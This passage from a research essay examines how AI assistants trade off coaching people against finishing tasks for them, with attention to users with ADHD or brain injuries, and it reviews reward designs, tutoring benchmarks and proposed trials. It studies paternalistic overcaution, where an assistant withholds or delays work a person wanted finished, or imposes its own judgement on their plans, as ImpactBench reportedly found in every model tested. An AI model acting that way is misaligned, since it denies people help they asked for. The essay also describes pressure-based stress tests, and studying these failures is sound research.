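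The method works best when errors are frequent, visible and minor. A walker takes thousands of steps, and a slightly misplaced foot does no harm. But someone may write only one appeal a year, and the help may not return until they have missed a deadline. A developer could reduce this risk by having the assistant gradually withdraw help only on practice letters or early drafts, and keep a full draft ready as the deadline approaches.

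### Rewarding a person's influence

All of these formulas need to know what the person is trying to do. Some researchers avoid this by rewarding an assistant for increasing the person's power to bring about different outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. They call this quantity empowerment:

empowerment = the highest possible value of I(action; future state)

The term I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the person's action helps predict what happens next. If each available action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. Someone who can bring about four outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone who can bring about eight has 3. If every action leads to the same outcome, the person has zero empowerment.

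*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to train assistants that didn't have to guess the person's goal. A wrong guess can make help worse than no help, for example by steering someone towards a place they don't want to go. Exact empowerment takes too long to calculate in complicated settings, so the researchers used a simpler measure based on how widely future states could vary. In a user study, people worked with the assistant to land a simulated spacecraft. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more efficient way to estimate a person's influence on future states and applied it to a cooperative cooking game.

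Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their coding assistant learned to write the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31 per cent more often.

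For an appeal letter, this assistant might fill in the policy number and the polite opening, then leave the argument to the person. The students with ADHD in Zhu and colleagues' study wanted a similar division of work. But people sometimes need to practise writing predictable text. A student learning to write formal letters, for example, may need practice with polite openings. And if the adult with ADHD gets stuck on the argument, the assistant would stop helping at the point where they need it most.

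A more basic problem is that researchers usually measure empowerment while the assistant is present. In another example with invented numbers, one assistant does everything for a person, who can bring about eight outcomes with it but only one without it. A second assistant coaches the person, who can then bring about four outcomes with or without it.

| | Empowerment with the assistant | Empowerment without it | Average if the assistant is available 90% of the time | Average if it is available half the time |
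|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that does everything | 3 bits | 0 bits | 2.7 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Assistant that coaches | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |

The first assistant scores higher if the measure covers only the times when the person has it, even though the person is helpless without it. In this case, including the times without it changes the result only if they make up more than a third of the total. As in the models of skill, a developer therefore needs to know how often people will have to manage alone. The weighted average could still be higher for an assistant that makes people dependent, and that may be the right answer for someone who is happy to depend on a reliable assistant.

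Empowerment also counts possible outcomes regardless of which ones the person wants. An appeal letter can't be rewritten once it is posted, so an assistant that tried only to keep options open might delay posting it, even though the adult with ADHD needs it sent before midnight.

### Training a model to teach

Developers can also reward what a learner manages to do after the help. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor through conversations with a simulated student, played by another language model. After each conversation, the simulated student tried to solve the problem. A separate model judged whether the tutor had taught properly, without simply giving away the answer. In simplified form, the reward was:

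reward = student's success rate + λ × (teaching score − 1)

The teaching score is 1 if the judge approves and 0 if not, so the tutor loses λ for poor teaching. Suppose the student succeeds 90 per cent of the time after being told the answer and 60 per cent of the time after good hints. With λ at 0, giving the answer earns 0.9 and hinting earns 0.6, so the tutor learns to give answers. With λ at 0.5, giving the answer earns 0.4 and hinting still earns 0.6, so the tutor learns to hint. By varying λ, the researchers could trade the student's success against the quality of the teaching. Their 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as larger commercial models such as LearnLM.

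The reward leaves out most of what can go wrong with a real student. A simulated student doesn't get bored or close the window. It also attempts the problem straight after the conversation, so the reward doesn't measure whether a student would remember the method a week later. If λ is too high, a tutor can score well by never revealing anything useful. The tutor might also learn to produce questions that the judge rates highly but that don't help the student.

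Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used records of real people in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants made a series of decisions with different kinds of AI support. From these records, the researchers trained programs to choose what support to give each person at each moment. One kind of program aimed for accurate decisions:

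reward = accuracy of the decisions made with AI support

The other kind aimed for learning:

reward = improvement in what the person knows about the task

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, programs trained for accuracy led to significantly better decisions than other kinds of support, while programs trained for learning improved learning only some of the time. A program can check a decision as soon as someone makes it, but learning shows up later and less clearly, so it gives a weaker signal to train on. Denton and colleagues describe this problem, and it remains even when developers try to reward the long-term effect.

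These results also show that "help people learn" is too vague to be a training objective. A developer has to choose how to test learning, how long to wait before the test, and whom to test. A tutor trained to improve students' immediate success with fractions may be poor at helping someone plan a week. No reward for learning will train an assistant to give the adult with ADHD the help they need tonight.

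### Settings and memory

An assistant has to guess less if people can say once what kind of help they want. The student might choose "hints only" for schoolwork. The person with the brain injury might prefer "ask me for the main argument, then write the rest", and the adult with ADHD might prefer "write a draft first and ask questions afterwards". People should be able to choose a different setting for each kind of task, because the same student may want a finished letter to a landlord who hasn't fixed the heating.

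People who have trouble with planning may never open a settings menu, so the assistant could offer to save a preference when it comes up in conversation, for instance after the person has asked for a full draft twice. It should then say what it saved and how to change it. OpenAI treats custom instructions and memory as product features separate from the Model Spec, so a user can't learn from the Spec alone what an assistant will store.

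Memory also lets an assistant connect a request to a goal the person mentioned months ago, but the goal may be out of date. The user in OpenAI's resignation example may since have bought the home or given up on buying one. An assistant should therefore record when the person stated a goal, and mention the goal to them rather than assume it has permission to act on it.

A useful memory can also reveal a lot about someone. An assistant might record that a person wants full drafts because of ADHD, a brain injury or a dispute over medical treatment. People who share the account, an employer who manages it, or someone who steals the company's data could see these details. The assistant often doesn't need to store the reason. "Write insurance letters in full" works just as well as "has ADHD and can't start letters" and reveals much less.

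Fading is harder to keep private, because an assistant that adjusts its help to a person's errors needs a record of those errors. After a year, it might have a dated list of every deadline the person missed and every letter they couldn't finish, which an employer or insurer could use against them. The assistant could keep the list on the person's device, or delete the details and keep only the current level of help. But if it deletes the details, the person can't check why it started helping more or less. Some people will prefer to say how much help they want each time, even though that gives them one more thing to remember.

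## Ways to test an assistant

A developer who designs an assistant to favor either teaching people or finishing tasks for them needs to test separately whether the assistant behaves as intended and whether people can do more on their own afterwards.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, sorted 14,637 chatbot replies from a university course on AI into five levels of help, from almost none to a complete solution. The chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, had no instructions about teaching. It solved the task in 55 per cent of its replies and explained how to solve it in another 40 per cent. About 2 per cent of its replies were hints or prompts to think.

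The average level of help a student received barely predicted their scores on three later exams taken without AI. Adding it to a prediction based on earlier results and the student's own messages explained only 1 or 2 percentage points more of the variation in scores, which could be chance. But almost all the students received a lot of help, so the data can't show what would have happened with a chatbot that mostly gave hints. A developer can use Lee and colleagues' scale to check whether new instructions change an assistant's replies, but would need a separate test to find out whether the change improves learning.

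### The Cognitive Atrophy Bench

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, tested how models reply to people who want emotional support. They call it "cognitive atrophy" when an AI's replies gradually shift coping, interpretation and decisions from the user to the AI.

The researchers took 1,576 real counselling conversations and had five models reply to the clients' messages, which produced 42,230 replies. Three clinical psychology experts wrote a 20-item scoring scheme, in which five items describe the client's message, ten describe the reply, and five flag particular risks. Seven trained reviewers learned to apply the scheme, and the researchers dropped the one who agreed least with the experts. The other six matched the experts' scores 78.8 per cent of the time. The reviewers made 5,324 judgements, so they did not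 rate all the replies.

The items about the reply and the risk flags combine into an index from 0 to 1, where higher is worse:

atrophy risk = (dependency + poorly judged empathy + response style + risk flags) ÷ 4

The dependency score rises when a model offers fixes and recommendations, makes assumptions about the user or tells them what to do. For single messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.80, 0.43, 0.27 and 0.58 on the four parts. Its average of 0.52 was the lowest risk of the five models, and GPT-5.3 had the highest at 0.61. Claude scored lower mostly because it asked open questions, one of three items under response style. If it had done as badly on that item as Gemini, Llama and Qwen, its average would have been about 0.58.

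All five models responded to signs of danger, but their replies barely depended on whether the client was asking for a solution. The models also asked fewer open questions as conversations went on. But the clients were talking to human counsellors, so the data don't show how they would have answered the models.

The index counts solutions and direct advice as risks even when someone has asked for them. That may suit counselling, but an assistant would score worse for writing the appeal letter that the adult with ADHD needs tonight. The name also overstates what the test measures, since Badawi and colleagues scored replies and did not measure any change in people. Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026) say in *When AI helps too much* that they don't claim a single conversation causes harm.

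### HumanAgencyBench

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
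| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

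A language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour, and an automated process selected 500 good and varied ones. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for every fault. In the learning test, a reply lost 7 points for giving the final answer, 5 for giving a method that required no thought, 4 for asking no guiding questions, and 2 for offering no direction for further learning. One reply had all four faults, which added up to 18 points, so it scored zero.

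Scores differed greatly between developers, but no developer did best at everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and averaged 59.5 per cent for deferring important decisions, compared with 17.8 per cent for xAI's. But they did worst at avoiding value manipulation, averaging 25.1 per cent compared with 56.2 per cent for Meta's. In the learning test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 62.0 per cent and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, scored 42.9 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

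People disagree about which replies support agency. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, the agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the agreement between o3 and the average person was 0.58. The automated marking is therefore reasonable by human standards, but an average can hide disagreement about how much help is right.

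Every message in the learning test asks for guidance without the answer, which is the biggest gap in testing whether a model can choose between doing and teaching. A model that gave everyone guiding questions would score well, even if it also gave them to adults who needed a finished letter. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves warn developers not to train models to maximise these scores.

### A test that adds pressure

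*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combined criteria from 26 benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench, and applied them to conversations of up to six turns. One model played the user and another judged the conversation. The ten models tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, did worst on learning and skill development, where they showed the desired behaviour in 45.9 per cent of tests and avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 16.3 per cent.

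One group of tests checks whether a model imposes its own judgement on someone's plans. No model avoided doing this in any of the conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues find a score of exactly zero suspicious, and think the scoring rules need checking before anyone blames the models.

The model playing the user had hidden instructions to push the assistant into failing, and mentioning a deadline was one way to do this. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. Claude asked for the student's own ideas, but under further pressure it wrote the whole essay. It's fair to count this as a failure when the user is a student. But a deadline is also a good reason to finish someone's insurance appeal, and developers who rely on a test that uses deadlines only as pressure would learn to make assistants ignore them. The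 researchers warn that these failure rates come from stress tests and don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

### When good coaching teaches nothing

A reply can contain a guiding question, a hint and some encouragement without teaching anyone anything. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching in some way. Only ten measured learning in real people, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the others studied parts of a tutor and never claimed to show learning. The reviewers conclude that AI tutors can teach, but that a high score for teaching quality doesn't establish that a tutor does. Students who used Ruffle&Riley, one of the tutors they describe, were more engaged than students who just read the material,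 but did not learn significantly more over the short term.

Tutoring benchmarks usually score only the tutor's side of the conversation. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) scored both sides of 9,490 chats from nine datasets. In the benchmark conversations, students mostly went along with the guidance. Real students using chatbots for their own work often ignored it, changed the subject or demanded the answer. Neagu and colleagues don't assume these students were wrong, because the chatbot's lesson may not have matched what the students were trying to learn.

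Testing with simulated students is much cheaper than testing with real ones, but language models are poor at imitating learners. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with what real pupils had written at the same point in a mathematics chat. When the pupil had made a mistake, models given one of four kinds of prompt made the same mistake only 1 to 3 per cent of the time. Models trained on real pupils' messages did so 5 to 8 per cent of the time. Matching the exact mistake is a demanding standard, but a tutor that can correct simulated pupils' mistakes may not have been tested on the ones real pupils make.

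Simulating a weak student is difficult partly because a model told to act like one can still produce the right answer, and its usual helpfulness tends to override the instruction. *StudentSim* (2026) calls this the competence paradox. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that researchers have to specify how a simulated learner should change when someone teaches it. If they get this wrong, a tutor may look effective only because the simulated learner improves too easily.

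Executive function is even harder to simulate. A model playing a user can write "I can't get started", but it replies immediately and has no real overdue letter to deal with. It also doesn't get worse at planning after three months without practice. Simulated users can still test whether an assistant keeps to its instructions when someone pushes back, but they can't show whether it leaves people more able.

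### Measuring people without the assistant

Testing whether a person's ability has changed requires measuring their unaided performance more than once. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) suggests that a low-risk scheduling assistant needs only light testing of this kind. That seems right for most users, but someone with a brain injury may be trying to rebuild the planning skills that the assistant would replace.

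Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose four measures. They start from three scores on the same kind of task, one for the person alone, one for the AI alone and one for both together:

Cognitive Amplification Index = (together − better score alone) ÷ better score alone

Dependency Ratio = AI alone ÷ together

Human Reliance Index = 1 − Dependency Ratio

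Human Cognitive Drift Rate = change in the person's score alone ÷ time between tests

In their example, an operator diagnoses 70 per cent of machine faults correctly, the AI diagnoses 80 per cent, and together they reach 92 per cent. The amplification index is (0.92 − 0.80) ÷ 0.80 = 0.15, so the two together do 15 per cent better than the AI alone. The Dependency Ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.92 = 0.87, and the Human Reliance Index is 0.13. If the operator's score alone then fell from 70 to 64 per cent in six months, the drift rate would be −1 percentage point a month, even with the joint score still at 92 per cent.

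The drift rate is the most useful of the four measures, because the others can't detect a loss of skill masked by the AI's help. The Dependency Ratio is misleading because it doesn't measure who did the work. If the person, the AI and the two together all score 90 per cent, the ratio is 1, which suggests complete dependence even if the person did everything.

Di Santi and Florida tried the measures only in a computer simulation with 1,000 artificial workers. In the first version, work done with AI was exactly as good as the AI's own work, so worker and AI together could never beat the AI alone. They then added a bonus that grew with the worker's skill, and the two together did better than either alone in 46 per cent of runs. Both results follow largely from the formulas, so they are not evidence about people.

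The simulation shows that the drift rate can miss a loss of skill. Workers who delegated everything ended up with very little skill, yet their average drift was −0.0004, close to the 0.0001 for workers who hardly used AI. This is probably because the researchers calculated drift near the end of each run, when the delegating workers had little skill left to lose. Researchers therefore need to test people before they start using an assistant. They also need a comparison group, because people recovering from a brain injury may improve whatever assistant they use.

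Di Santi and Florida recommend improving joint performance only if the person's own ability doesn't fall. Under that rule, an assistant would fail if someone happily gave up writing their own insurance appeals. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), which deals with emotional support, is more flexible. It considers reliance together with changes in ability, who makes the decisions and whether the person still has human support. It also accepts reliance that people endorse, as long as they direct the AI towards their own goals and judge the result.

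### A proposed test with paired requests

None of these benchmarks checks systematically whether an assistant gives more help when someone needs the task done and less when they want to learn. A test for executive function could do this with pairs of requests that differ in only one fact. The version proposed below has not been tried.

| What differs | First version | Second version | Right response |
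|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "I want to learn to write these" | "I just need it sent" | Coach the first person and write the letter for the second |
| Deadline | Asked last month to practise, and the appeal is due in two weeks | Asked last month to practise, and the appeal is due tonight | Coach the first person and write the letter for the second |
| Impairment | Wants a finished letter | Wants a finished letter and mentions having ADHD | Write the letter for both |
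| Impairment | Wants to learn | Wants to learn and mentions a brain injury | Coach both, perhaps in smaller steps for the second |

The impairment pairs test whether an assistant makes assumptions about disabled people. A diagnosis may be a reason to change how the assistant helps, but not to overrule what someone has said they want. The full test should also include planning a week, starting a report, paying a bill and returning to unfinished work. In some conversations, the person should say "just write it" after the assistant's first question, to test whether the assistant stops teaching.

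Two kinds of mistake would count equally. Unwanted takeover means doing work the person wanted to practise. Unwanted teaching means withholding or delaying work the person wanted finished, or burying it in a lesson. A one-sentence offer to explain the letter would not count as unwanted teaching.

score = 1 − (takeover rate + unwanted teaching rate) ÷ 2

The takeover rate is the share of requests calling for coaching in which the assistant does the task instead. The unwanted teaching rate is the share of requests calling for finished work in which it coaches instead. The score is 1 minus the average of the two rates. An assistant that always does the task has a takeover rate of 100 per cent and an unwanted teaching rate of 0, so it scores 0.5, as does one that always coaches. An assistant with a takeover rate of 10 per cent and an unwanted teaching rate of 20 per cent scores 0.85. With 200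 requests of each kind, a true error rate of 10 per cent would usually produce a measured rate between 6 and 14 per cent.

People with ADHD, people with brain injuries, teachers and occupational therapists should agree on the right responses to each pair of requests before anyone sees the assistant's replies. If they can't agree on a pair, researchers should report it separately instead of scoring it. Raters should not know which version of the request the assistant received when they judge how much of the task it did. Researchers should also keep some pairs secret so that developers can't train an assistant on the answers.

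### A proposed trial

An assistant that passes the paired test may still leave people no better at managing their lives. Finding out would take a randomised trial, and the design here is also only a proposal. It would recruit adults who have trouble planning or starting tasks and don't yet rely on an AI assistant for them. Chance would assign them to one of three groups:

- an assistant that finishes tasks unless the person asks for coaching
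- the same assistant, but coaching unless the person asks for finished work
- the tools and support they already use

Each person would choose six goals, such as paying bills on time, answering letters or finishing a course. The researchers would pick three at random for the person to work on with the assistant. The person would agree not to discuss the other three with the assistant, much as the CO-OP researchers left some goals untrained.

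| Period | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 weeks | Everyone works without the assistant, and the researchers record how much they get done |
| Use | 12 weeks | Two groups use the assistant for three of their goals |
| Withdrawal | 2 weeks | Everyone works without the assistant again |
| Return | 3 months | People who had the assistant can use it as they like |
| Follow-up | 2 weeks | Everyone works without the assistant a final time |

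The main outcome would be the share of planned steps that people complete on time during the first period without the assistant, counting only the three goals they never discussed with it. This would test whether what they learned transfers to other goals. At the start of each period without the assistant, people would list the steps and dates for all six goals. Staff who don't know which group anyone is in would then check for evidence, such as a payment receipt or a sent email, rather than rely on self-ratings alone.

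The researchers should also measure:

- how much people complete with the assistant, including missed deadlines
- how much they complete alone on the goals they did discuss with it
- how long tasks take and what people do with any time they save
- how tired or distressed they feel, and how much relatives have to help
- whether they are content to keep relying on the assistant
- how they handle an unfamiliar task, such as organising a complaint

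The coaching group might do better without the assistant but finish less while it is available. People could learn from that result what they gain and lose by choosing coaching, though it would not show that coaching is better for everyone.

A standardised effect of 0.2 is small but could still matter. The average person in the better group would do better than about 58 per cent of the other group. If people's completion rates typically vary by 25 percentage points, it amounts to a difference of 5 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the trial would need:

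people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

If a fifth of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit 490 per group, or 1,470 in total. By the same formula, a trial with 87 participants, like the one that tested CO-OP in Toronto, can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.6 or larger. Adjusting for people's starting scores could reduce the number of participants needed, but only if those scores predict the later ones. The calculation allows for just one main comparison, which should be between the two versions of the assistant.

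Some participants would use other chatbots, including during the withdrawal. The researchers should ask about this regularly and still analyse everyone in their original group. With permission, they should also read a sample of conversations to check that the two versions behaved differently. If most people in the coaching group kept asking for finished work, the trial would provide little evidence about coaching, though it would show what people choose.

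### Withdrawing an aid that people depend on

Liu and colleagues took their chatbot away without warning, which does little harm when the task is a few fraction problems. Someone who relies on an assistant to pay rent could lose their home if a test did the same. Some participants will probably do badly without the assistant, since the stroke patients in the NeuroPage research lost their gains after returning the pager.

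Participants should know the dates of each withdrawal of the assistant's help before they agree to take part. The assistant should keep helping throughout with medication, rent, benefits, legal deadlines and anything else where one mistake could cause serious harm, and these tasks should not count towards the main outcome. Each person should also have someone to contact if things go wrong.

People must be able to get the assistant back at any time without giving a reason. This makes the results harder to interpret, because those who are struggling most will be the first to ask. If the researchers left these people out of the analysis, the assistant would seem to cause less dependence than it does. The researchers should instead count these people's remaining steps as not completed alone, report how many people asked for the assistant back, and check whether the conclusion changes under other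 assumptions.

People who already depend on an assistant should not have to give it up for two weeks to take part in research. With their consent, researchers could pause its help with one low-risk task at a time, such as planning a weekly shop, and restore it as soon as the person runs into trouble. Everyone in the main trial should be able to keep the assistant afterwards. Otherwise, some would lose help they had come to need because of the study.
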